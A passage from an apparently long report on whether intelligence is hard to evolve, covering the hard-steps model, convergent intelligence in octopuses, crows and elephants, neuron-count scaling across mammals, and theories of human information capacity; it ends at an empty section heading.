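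### Estimating how rare success is

Most researchers using the model assume that the steps are hard and estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and estimated how long each would typically take. They used up to four: the origin of life, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sex, and human intelligence. Before taking the dates into account, they treated every order of magnitude from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years as equally likely for each step's typical time.

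With all four steps, this starting point gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Taking the dates into account lowered that probability to 0.03%. With only two steps, the origin of life and the emergence of intelligence, it fell from 42% to 2.6%.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. The dates rule out very short typical times, but they fit a typical time of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10¹⁹ years. Most of the remaining probability is therefore on extremely long times, because the starting assumptions put so much there. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculated that, with three steps, the limit would have to be about 40 billion years to give even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 10% chance of success. They consider such a low limit unreasonable,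 and they have a good case for the origin of life, since nobody knows how it happened. But many people already expect a smooth path of small improvements from ape to human, and for them a low limit on that step is reasonable.

The hard-steps model also leads to a prediction about planets around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars that can last a trillion years. If these planets were as suitable for life as Earth and stayed habitable 200 times as long, four hard steps would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times as likely to be completed on them. Almost all observers would then live around red dwarfs. Since we don't, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than ours. Astronomers and climate modelers may be able to test this. Evidence that red dwarf planets are well suited to complex life would count against the model.

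### Waiting for oxygen

Geologists can give several reasons why intelligence would arrive late even if it evolved easily, though Carter found it hard to think of one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major change happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

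The main example is oxygen. The atmosphere had almost none for the first half of Earth's history. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reached that level for good only about 400 million years ago. If this period lasts another 1.1 billion years, we did not appear late in it, because we arrived 400 million years into a total of 1.5 billion.

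Some of the major changes seem to have happened only once, which a supporter of hard steps can cite as evidence. Mills and colleagues reply that this may be misleading, because ancient examples could have died out without leaving recognizable fossils. For instance, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their light-capturing structures by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first organisms to make a change can also prevent others from repeating it, by taking over the niche or altering the environment. Humans may have done this by driving other hominins to extinction.

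Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps. Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepting that any one of the changes might have been delayed until the environment allowed it. He objects that this doesn't explain why the gaps between the major changes are similar to each other and to the time remaining, as the hard-steps model predicts. He also thinks that because we see no sign of other civilizations, something on the path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely unlikely. Without hard steps, it would have to be an event with only one chance to succeed, and the paper doesn't suggest one that is unlikely enough.

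The similar gaps between evolutionary steps are weaker evidence for the hard steps model than they seem. The gaps between the five changes that Mills and colleagues examined, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, differ by a factor of only two or three. If steps fell at random times, the longest of four or five gaps would be at most three times the shortest in only about 4% to 10% of cases. Hard steps should be evenly spaced on average across many planets, but quite unevenly spaced on any one planet. The regularity probably comes partly from how people choose which steps to list. For example, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) requires candidate steps to be well spaced, so their spacing can't also be evidence for the model.

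The objection about the empty sky concerns the whole path to a civilization that spreads through space. Even if it is right, the unlikely step could be the origin of life or something still ahead of us, and brains could still have evolved easily.

Watson combines the two explanations by proposing that a few unlikely biological changes set off slow changes to the whole planet. About half a billion years passed between the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the buildup of oxygen in the air, and more than a billion between the first eukaryotes and large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years of such delays from the window leaves 4 billion. Having 1.1 billion years left over is then consistent with two or three hard steps, the same number that Watson's model gives. Subtracting the delays hardly affects the limit for the human line, since with three hard steps in 4 billion years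 the chance of a gap under six million years is still only about 0.5%.

Telescopes may help settle the disagreement. If the environment set the pace of evolution and its changes were predictable, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson expects astronomers probably won't find any. Either result would be better evidence about photosynthesis than about brains. Oxygen has been plentiful for 400 million years, so a lack of it can't explain why human-level intelligence appeared only at the end of that time.

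### The first step and the last

Of all the proposed hard steps, the origin of life has the most informative date. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compares the hypothesis that life usually starts quickly on planets like Earth with the hypothesis that it usually takes longer than the window. An early start is not automatically evidence for the first hypothesis, since intelligence may need 4 billion years to follow, and then only planets with an early start would have observers. Allowing for this, Kipping derives minimum odds in favor of a quick start. For the dates that matter here, they are

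T / (2t),

where T is how long the Earth supports life and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. Kipping uses T = 5.3 billion years. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of about 4 to 1. With the more recent date of 4.2 billion years for the last common ancestor of everything now alive, t is only about 200 million years and the odds are 13 to 1.

Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that planets like Earth may be rare. The odds also assume that intelligence was the only other hard step. With more hard steps, the first would tend to happen earlier in the window, so an early date would be less surprising. With five hard steps in total, the first would fall in the first 200 million years on about 18% of successful planets, and the odds would drop to between 5 and 6 to 1. That is still evidence that life starts easily, though fairly modest.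 If life does start easily, the later steps are more likely to have been hard, because something other than life's origin has to explain our late arrival.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were harder than the rest. This is close to Carter's original pair, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. A bottleneck, as the paper defines it, requires a code that represents something else, a mechanism that interprets the code, and a loop in which the code helps to specify or maintain its interpreter. Cells meet these conditions because the molecules that translate genes into proteins are themselves built from instructions in the genes. Neither the code nor the interpreter is much use without the other, so they had to evolve together. Photosynthesis and eukaryotic cells may have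 been difficult for other reasons, but they don't involve this problem. Language poses a similar problem, because a new symbol is no use to a speaker until someone else can understand it.

Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck, and that populations slightly outside this range are pushed further away. They present this as a conjecture and don't calculate how long crossing would take. That time depends on whether a crude version of the new ability is already useful. If a few words help a group that has no grammar, language can develop in small stages, and the bottleneck may not be hard to cross.

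The dates give the conjecture only limited support. If the genetic code and language were the only hard steps, the code should have appeared, on average, about a third of the way through the window. All living things inherited the code from their last common ancestor, so it existed by 4.2 billion years ago, within the first 4% of the window. The step would happen this early on only about 7% of successful planets, unless early life was so fragile that it had to happen quickly or not at all. Language appeared recently, which the model allows for a last hard step, but so did every other change proposed as the decisive one in human evolution.

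## What other intelligent animals show

Our existence guarantees that we will find one intelligent lineage on Earth, however difficult its evolution was. This selection effect doesn't guarantee a second, so it can't explain cases where separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait (convergent evolution).

Suppose that getting from a simple nervous system to the intelligence of a crow is a hard step, with an expected wait of a trillion years. Our own ancestors must have taken a similar step, or we wouldn't be here. But the chance of another lineage doing the same within 570 million years would be about 0.06%, and the chance of at least two others doing it would be about one in six million. Even with an expected wait of 5.5 billion years, the shortest that counts as hard, the chance of at least two others is only 0.5%. These figures are rough, because people went looking for clever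 animals and decided afterwards what counted as clever. Still, repeated success is hard to explain as extraordinary luck if the successes were independent.

How independently intelligence evolved in each animal depends on what its last common ancestor with humans already had. In the table, "pallium" means the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, which includes the cortex in mammals.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans (years ago) | What it probably had |
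|---|---:|---|
| Octopuses | 560 to 600 million | Neurons, but no centralized brain |
| Crows and parrots | 300 to 320 million | A brain with a simple pallium |
| Elephants | about 100 million | A mammal's brain with a layered cortex |

### Octopuses

The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal, and earthworms and nematodes also descend from it. *A non-invasive method to genotype cephalopod sex by quantitative PCR* dates this ancestor to about 600 million years ago, before centralized nervous systems evolved. That is slightly older than Carlisle and colleagues' date for the first neurons, so the ancestor probably lived a little later.

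An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and a mouse has about 70 million. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, an octopus has about ten thousand times as many neurons as most other mollusks. Octopuses must therefore have evolved nearly all of their nervous system separately from vertebrates.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that octopuses have escaped from aquarium tanks, solved puzzles, unscrewed jar lids and carried shells as shields. Few people would have predicted such behavior in a relative of the clam, but it is hard to rank against an ape's. Escaping from a tank takes a boneless body as well as intelligence, and *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* warns against treating other animals' minds as weaker versions of our own.

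Much of the octopus nervous system is in the arms. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that about 330 million of the 500 million neurons are outside the brain, where they can coordinate some sensing and movement without it. In *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024) found that the main nerve cord in each arm is made of repeated segments. Nerves leave through the gaps between segments and take different paths from one gap to the next, so several neighboring segments must work together to control the muscles. The 2024 paper also says the arm cords have four times as many neurons as the central brain. That ratio is higher than the first paper's figures imply, perhaps because Olson and her colleagues don't count the large visual lobes as part of the brain.

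The octopus brain has more than 30 lobes. One of them, the vertical lobe, is essential for learning associations. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, traced its wiring through 892 very thin slices of tissue under an electron microscope. Incoming fibers spread their signals over 22 million small neurons, which pass them on to a much smaller number of output cells. About half a million larger neurons each collect many inputs and limit the activity.

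The part of an insect's brain that forms associations has the same fan-out and fan-in, and so does the mammalian cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. In the octopus, each of the 22 million small neurons receives only one input, whereas neurons in the same position in other animals usually combine several. Evolution seems to have produced a similar network with different parts.

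### Crows and parrots

Experiments have shown that birds do much more than act on reflex. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. An African gray parrot named Alex could count and identify objects. For the first half of the twentieth century, neuroanatomists had assumed that birds acted mostly on reflex, because a bird's brain has nothing that looks like the six-layered cortex of a mammal.

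Another experiment, described in *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior*, used scrub jays, which belong to the crow family. The jays hid a preferred food, which spoiled, and a less preferred food, which kept. If they could return soon, they searched for the preferred food. After a long delay, they went to the food that would still be edible, so they must have remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* compares ravens directly with apes.

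The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird does much the same with a 10-gram brain as a chimpanzee does with 400 grams. This is partly because birds' neurons are smaller and closer together. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons by turning brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and calculating the total from a few small samples. Parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows, had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also had a much larger share of their neurons in the pallium, which is part of the forebrain. As a result, the largest-brained of these birds had at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

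The neuron count resolves the puzzle of how such a small brain can do so much, but it doesn't show that the number of neurons makes these birds clever. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium also invented more new behaviors, which is suggestive but only a correlation.

Crow and parrot brains differ somewhat. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes a relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum that is greatly enlarged in parrots but not in other birds. Parrots have about 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while songbirds have about one and mammals 0.26.

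### Did bird and mammal circuits evolve separately?

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten mapped a region of the bird forebrain that researchers had associated with reflexes, and found circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them from their common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the bird region and the mammalian cortex grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved independently. If Karten is right, the circuits evolved only once and can't count as two separate successes.

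In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that bear on this question. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a circuit in which one kind of neuron receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To find out when each kind forms, the researchers injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take up, and later looked for the marked neurons.

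In mice, some cortical neurons form before the ones that receive sensory signals, and the neurons that form last combine signals. In Karten's region of the chick brain, the receiving neurons form first, and the last neurons to form don't join the circuit. The chick's circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mostly becomes the amygdala and areas for smell. A single stem cell in a mouse can produce every type of neuron in the circuit, but in a chick it takes at least two stem cells to produce them all.

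The researchers then compared which genes were active in each cell. Inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, were very similar in the two species. Excitatory neurons, which activate others and carry the signal through the circuit, had mostly diverged. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) reports the same contrast except in the hippocampal regions, where the excitatory neurons had also stayed similar.

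The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck et al., 2025), found more signs of inheritance. It used deep learning to compare stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in a cell. By this measure, excitatory neurons in one part of the bird pallium resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

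Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favor independent evolution, but they acknowledge that their method can't rule out a shared origin. A circuit might stay the same for 320 million years while the way an embryo builds it changes. Their main reply is that no other brain circuit that biologists regard as inherited develops so differently across species. They had previously found that the cerebellum, for example, forms in much the same order across species. But geckos complicate the comparison, since one of their circuits forms in an order like the mouse's and another in an order like the chick's. The common ancestor may have had the beginnings of both. Experts who read the three studies disagreed about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth, and *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still describes a long-standing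 debate about which regions correspond.

The sensory circuits of birds and mammals more likely evolved independently. Even if both groups inherited them from a common ancestor, as Karten proposed, lizards and turtles also descend from that ancestor and are not known to make hooks, so most of crows' intelligence must have evolved later.

*Conscious birds* describes layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex, but only in the sensory parts of the pallium. Planning and self-control depend on a different area, the nidopallium caudolaterale, which does a similar job to the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Birds therefore seem to do their most apelike thinking with tissue that lacks this cortex-like structure.

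### Elephants

Elephants are a weaker test, because the ancestor they share with us already had a layered cortex. They use tools, and some have recognized themselves in mirrors. Some researchers consider them comparable to great apes, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* rates them below chimpanzees in both abilities, despite their excellent long-term memory.

Brain size increased separately in the human and elephant lineages. *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, reports that brain size relative to body size grew tenfold over elephant evolution. In both lineages, there was also unusually rapid change in genes for the proteins that help cells use oxygen to produce energy, which a large brain needs in large amounts.

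In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, about three times the human average. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, where they may help control the trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a person's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in people.

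### How many designs work

Animals with differently wired brains can have similar abilities, at least up to the level of a crow. Mammals have a layered cortex, birds plan using clusters of neurons, and octopuses have a ring of lobes around the throat and most of their neurons in their arms. This suggests that flexible problem-solving doesn't depend on one precise arrangement of neurons.

The same evidence also shows some limits on how intelligent brains can be designed. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, though she called the possibilities outside vertebrates "a wild west". The three-part sensory circuit is one example of these limits, and the fan-out and fan-in of the octopus's vertical lobe, which recurs in insects and in the cerebellum, is another. Perhaps only a few small circuits work well, but there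 are many ways to grow them and combine them into a brain.

As with Worden's fish, a design can be extremely rare among all possible designs and still be easy to find, if each stage of building it is useful. So we can't infer from three or four clever lineages whether one arrangement in a thousand works or one in 10¹⁰⁰, only that evolution had time to find paths to several that work.

### What the lineages had in common

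All of these animals inherited traits from their last common ancestor with us, and evolving those traits may have been the part that required luck. Human, octopus and insect eyes, for example, have very different structures, and complex eyes evolved separately in these groups. But all of these eyes detect light with proteins from one ancient family, the opsins, and some of the same genes control their growth. The separate origins of complex eyes therefore don't show that eyes are easy to evolve from scratch, because opsins could have been extraordinarily hard to evolve.

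Inhibitory neurons could be a similar case in brains. Birds and mammals inherited most types of these neurons from a common ancestor, and even lampreys, whose lineage split off before vertebrates had jaws, have recognizably similar ones. If intelligence depended on the lucky evolution of these neurons, comparing birds and mammals would not reveal this.

Comparing ourselves with octopuses avoids this problem for anything that evolved in vertebrates, but not for neurons, which we and octopuses both inherited from a wormlike ancestor. Comb jellies may have evolved neurons independently, though biologists still dispute this, and none has become intelligent. Intelligence may still require a rare kind of neuron that the wormlike ancestor happened to have. If so, a programmer whose simulated neurons lacked the crucial feature could fail to produce intelligence.

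Shared events could also have helped several lineages at once. Older charts of fossil brain sizes suggest that relative brain size hardly increased during the age of the dinosaurs and began to rise soon after an asteroid ended that age 66 million years ago. If dinosaurs had been keeping cleverer animals from evolving, then crows, elephants and people all owe their intelligence to the same accident, and we shouldn't count them as separate evidence about how often intelligence evolves on other planets. The charts don't cover octopuses, whose soft bodies rarely fossilize, and the extinction probably had different effects in the sea, where octopuses live.

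This objection is less damaging to an argument about AI. On this account, the dinosaurs kept the benefits of intelligence from outweighing its drawbacks, which has no bearing on how hard an intelligent brain is to design. An engineer can select for intelligence without needing an event like the asteroid impact to make it advantageous.

### From crow to human

Convergence is therefore good evidence that there were no hard steps between the wormlike ancestor and an animal that learns flexibly, remembers particular events and uses tools. That period covers roughly 96% of the time since the first nervous systems. It remains an open question whether there were hard steps earlier, such as the origin of life or of neurons, or in the last 1%, since the split from chimpanzees.

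Shulman lists three ways to interpret the intelligence of other animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from the common ancestor we share with them. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee and ours. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, one that could keep improving as it grew.

Nobody knows whether other animals' brains could be extended to human level. The elephant shows that a brain can have three times as many neurons as ours and still be far less capable if the neurons are in the wrong place. Birds need to fly, which limits how heavy their brains can be, but the same design might still work in a larger brain. Octopuses might gain little from a better brain because they have so little time to learn. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* notes that many species live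 short, solitary lives and die after breeding once, so they have little chance to learn from each other.

The lack of a second technological species does not necessarily mean that the last stretch is hard, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals, but Neanderthals were such close relatives that they would hardly have counted as an independent success.

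Even without such interference, we should expect to be alone. If human-level intelligence evolved so easily that some new lineage reached it every 50 million years on average, the chance of another arriving in the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed would be only 0.6%. If the average wait were a trillion years, the chance would be practically zero. And if another lineage had arrived long before us and taken over, its members would be asking this question instead of us. We would almost certainly find no equals whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so we can learn very little from their absence.

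Dolphins and whales may offer a slightly better test. Their ancestors entered the water around 60 million years ago, and many species have large brains and complicated social lives. Without hands, a dolphin with human-level intelligence could probably never have built the technology to take over the land, so such a species could have existed for millions of years without preventing our evolution. As far as anyone can tell, no such species ever existed. That counts a little against the idea that the last step to human-level intelligence is very easy, though an animal that can't make tools or light a fire may also gain less from that intelligence.

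## Whether larger brains explain the human difference

Human brains weigh about three times as much as chimpanzee brains. If the extra tissue is mostly more of the same, then the last stage, from ape to human, needed little new design, and evolution could have completed it in small steps without much luck. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel makes the best-known case for this view, describing the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with more neurons.

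### Counting neurons

Herculano-Houzel's counts come from the isotropic fractionator, the method that Olkowicz and colleagues used on birds. A researcher turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in a few drops. A dye makes every nucleus visible, and an antibody marks those from neurons to show what share of the total they make up.

The counts show that brain mass is a poor guide to the number of neurons, because, as *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains, the relation differs between orders of mammals. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, use these rules for the number of cortical neurons in a brain of M grams:

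- primates: 27 million × M^0.933
- whales and even-toed hoofed mammals: 25 million × M^0.600

A primate brain with twice the mass of another has 91% more cortical neurons, but in whales and giraffes the same doubling adds only 52%. In most mammals, neurons become larger and sparser as their number in the cortex grows, while in primates they stay nearly as dense.

People fit the primate rule only roughly. It predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of 1,460 grams, but people average about 16.3 billion. Chimpanzees also fall short, with 6 to 7 billion instead of the predicted 8.2 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that people have a normal primate ratio of cortical neurons to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, and that some other primates have a higher ratio.

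An animal that followed the scaling rule for whales and hoofed mammals would need a brain of about 48 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a person, and one that followed the rule for elephants and their relatives would need about 23 kilograms. These figures extrapolate far beyond any real brain, but they illustrate Shulman's idea that our ancestors may have had an unusually extensible nervous system. The primate pattern was probably not a rare accident, though, since birds also pack their neurons tightly, and raccoons have twice as many neurons as expected for their brain size.

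The table gives counts from Herculano-Houzel's method, except for the pilot whale.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | about 30 billion (inferred) | 6–7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | – | 2.9 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
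| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | – | 37.2 billion (disputed) |

The chimpanzee total is a guess based on close relatives. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and an orangutan's brain is nearly the same size as a chimpanzee's. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) argues that the human total could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, but even 61 billion would be about twice the chimpanzee figure.

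If we leave out the pilot whale, people have by far the most cortical neurons. But Herculano-Houzel originally proposed that ability depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure an elephant should be about three times as capable as a person. After counting the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues emphasized the cortex alone. This change is reasonable, since the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons may well control its trunk. But a measure chosen after seeing the results needs a new test, and whales provide one.

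### The pilot whale

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more than twice as many cortical neurons as Herculano-Houzel found in people. They took small samples from random positions in the cortex of ten animals killed in a Faroese hunt, counted the neurons under a microscope, and used the counts to estimate the total for the whole cortex. If they are right, either the number of cortical neurons doesn't determine intelligence or pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has recognized.

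Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such figures are far too high. They used the isotropic fractionator on half the brain of one minke whale and calculated that the whole cortex had 3.2 billion neurons. An earlier study based on microscope samples had estimated 12.8 billion for the same species. Their rule predicts only 3 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species Mortensen's group studied. They attribute the higher estimates to small samples. The earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain and Mortensen's group counted an average of 198, while the density of neurons in the minke's cortex varied almost fourfold from place to place.

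Small samples don't seem enough to explain the excess. They make results scatter in both directions, and a count of 198 has a random error of only about 7%. The estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. An excess of that size in every animal would require a consistent mistake, such as counting other cells as neurons.

The newer method could also be consistently wrong. If the antibody fails to mark some whale neurons, they would be hard to notice among the 133 billion other cells in the minke's cortex. An old count through the full depth of a fin whale's cortex found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, nearly three times the minke figure. At that density, a pilot whale would have about 8 billion cortical neurons, more than a chimpanzee and half as many as a person. Counting neurons in the same whale brain with both methods would probably settle the question.

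Whale neurons may also do less than primate neurons. Minke whale neurons have fewer contact points for incoming signals than giraffe neurons, and all of them contain a protein that produces heat, so they may spend some of their energy keeping the brain warm. This explanation may be right, but with enough adjustments of this kind, almost any ranking would fit the scaling view.

### Relative size and tests of ability

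Before neuron counts were available, the usual measure was the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass typical of a mammal with its body mass. Typical brain mass grows roughly as the three-quarter power of body mass, so doubling body mass increases it by about 68%. People have a quotient of 7 or 8, the highest of any species. Whales and dolphins have about 3 on average, and African elephants have 1.3, about the same as a squirrel or a camel.

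The quotient puts people in first place but ranks other animals badly. Capuchin monkeys have higher quotients than great apes, although the apes are more flexible and solve harder problems. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues ranked non-human primates by their results in published experiments and found that absolute brain size predicted the ranking better than the quotient did. One reason is that the quotient depends on body weight as well as brain size. If a species evolved to half its former weight and kept the same brain, its quotient would rise by 68%.

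*Scaling the human niche* (2025) concludes that absolute brain size matters, and that people have so many neurons because they are large-bodied members of the primates, an order that already had large brains. Body size can't be the whole explanation, because gorillas are larger than people but have brains of only about 570 grams.

*The comparative science of "self-control"* describes the largest direct comparison, a 2014 study by Evan MacLean and colleagues that tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In one, the animal repeatedly found food in the same place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder, which the experimenter then replaced with a transparent one. Animals that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the wall. Absolute brain volume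 predicted success better than any other factor in the study, including the species' social group size.

*Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that the correlation with brain size was statistically significant only among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01), with no sign of one among the other mammals (p = 0.71). Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, gave the cylinder test to great tits, which passed 80% of the time, almost as often as apes and crows. A great tit's brain has a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's, so even with very tightly packed neurons, it can have only a small fraction as many. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones on a self-control task, but that birds as a group matched primates with much larger brains. If great tits do nearly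 as well as chimpanzees on a test, it probably doesn't measure whatever separates chimpanzees from people.

Other kinds of tests give mixed results. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a survey in which mammals and birds with larger brains used more tools and invented more new behaviors, and a problem-solving experiment with 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success. Carnivores are a difficult group for this question because their brain size doesn't closely match their number of neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* compared eight carnivore species and found that dogs had the most neurons, even though some of the others had larger brains.

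Another weakness of these comparisons is that species with large brains differ from other species in many other ways. Breeding experiments avoid much of this problem. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) studied guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. Relative brain mass differed by more than 15% between the lines, with a matching difference in the number of neurons. Earlier experiments had found that the lines also differed in learning and other abilities. This is good evidence that extra neurons can help within one basic brain design, at least in guppies.

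Among people, brain volume has a correlation of only about 0.2 with scores on intelligence tests, so differences in volume account for about 4% of the variation in scores. Someone with a brain one standard deviation larger than average would score about three IQ points higher on average. Much besides volume therefore affects ability, but this doesn't refute the scaling view, because everyone's brain is already far larger than an ape's, and the causes of differences among people may not be the causes of differences between species.

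### More capacity instead of a new ability

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi present the most ambitious recent version of the scaling view. They propose that evolution increased the brain's general information capacity, meaning how much information it can store and pass between its systems in a given time. Humans could then learn language, mathematics and complicated tool use. They reject "silver bullet" theories, in which one special adaptation, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds, made humans different. Such theories have trouble explaining why people are also better at so many other things, including simple memory tasks.

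The theory predicts that other animals will have partial success at abilities thought to be uniquely human, and there are many examples. Crows and monkeys can learn patterns with nested parts. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can judge whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. A bonobo and a child grew up with similar language training, and the bonobo understood fairly complex spoken requests, including differences in word order. But during nine months of testing, the average length of the bonobo's own utterances stayed slightly above one unit of meaning, while the child's grew from 1.9 to 3.2.

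It also predicts that people will do better on basic tasks unrelated to any special human skill. In one such task, choosing the odd one out of three objects, chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203, and six-year-olds needed 96. To tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy, macaques needed 400 trials and people needed 30.

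Cantlon and Piantadosi's third prediction, that a small increase in capacity can produce a large change in ability, matters most for this report. In their example, a learner that can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB sees ABA and can't detect that AB repeats. In a computer model that searched for the shortest rule behind a sequence, learners with room for fewer than four or five items found almost no useful rules, because memorizing such a short sequence took no more space than describing it with a rule. Learners with slightly more memory began to find rules that also applied to longer sequences. If brains work this way, their steady growth could have led to a jump in ability.

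They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, it can recognize only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. It can't check, for example, that a string has as many As as Bs. This threshold is real, but it concerns how memory grows with input length. A chimpanzee's brain and a human's are both finite, so the theorem doesn't put a threshold between them.

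The model with four or five items is more relevant, but some apes seem to have enough memory already. After a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five numerals flashed briefly on a screen about as well as people did. With six, they scored 65% and people scored 80%. So if four or five items are enough for discovering rules, memory capacity for this kind of item can't fully explain the difference between apes and humans.

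The large gaps in learning speed may also partly reflect how animals understand the task. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, tested sequences whose order had a physical effect. An experimenter put a paper towel and a reward into a tube above a box. The animal could get the reward if the towel went in first and blocked the tube, but otherwise the reward fell out of reach. One chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart after 324 trials, while bonobos in an earlier study failed to distinguish arbitrary color sequences in 2,400. But this was only one animal, and most of the monkeys never got past the training. The results for children are more informative. When the sequence had no causal connection to the reward, children found the task difficult until age 10 or 11, years after they had learned to speak in long sentences. Failing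 such a task therefore doesn't show that an animal lacks the memory for language.

Cantlon and Piantadosi link capacity to a denser cortex, but people have fewer cortical neurons per gram of brain than chimpanzees do, about 11 million compared with about 14 million. The total number of cortical neurons fits the theory much better. The theory would also be easier to test if researchers could measure capacity separately from the abilities it is supposed to explain, which Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge is difficult.

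Capacity alone also leaves a long delay unexplained. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyzed sequences of marks left by some of the first hunter-gatherers in central Europe. Producing these sequences took about as much information capacity, in this sense, as producing the earliest stage of the script that developed into Mesopotamian writing. People therefore seem to have had the capacity for such a script more than 30,000 years before they invented it.

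### How hominin brains grew

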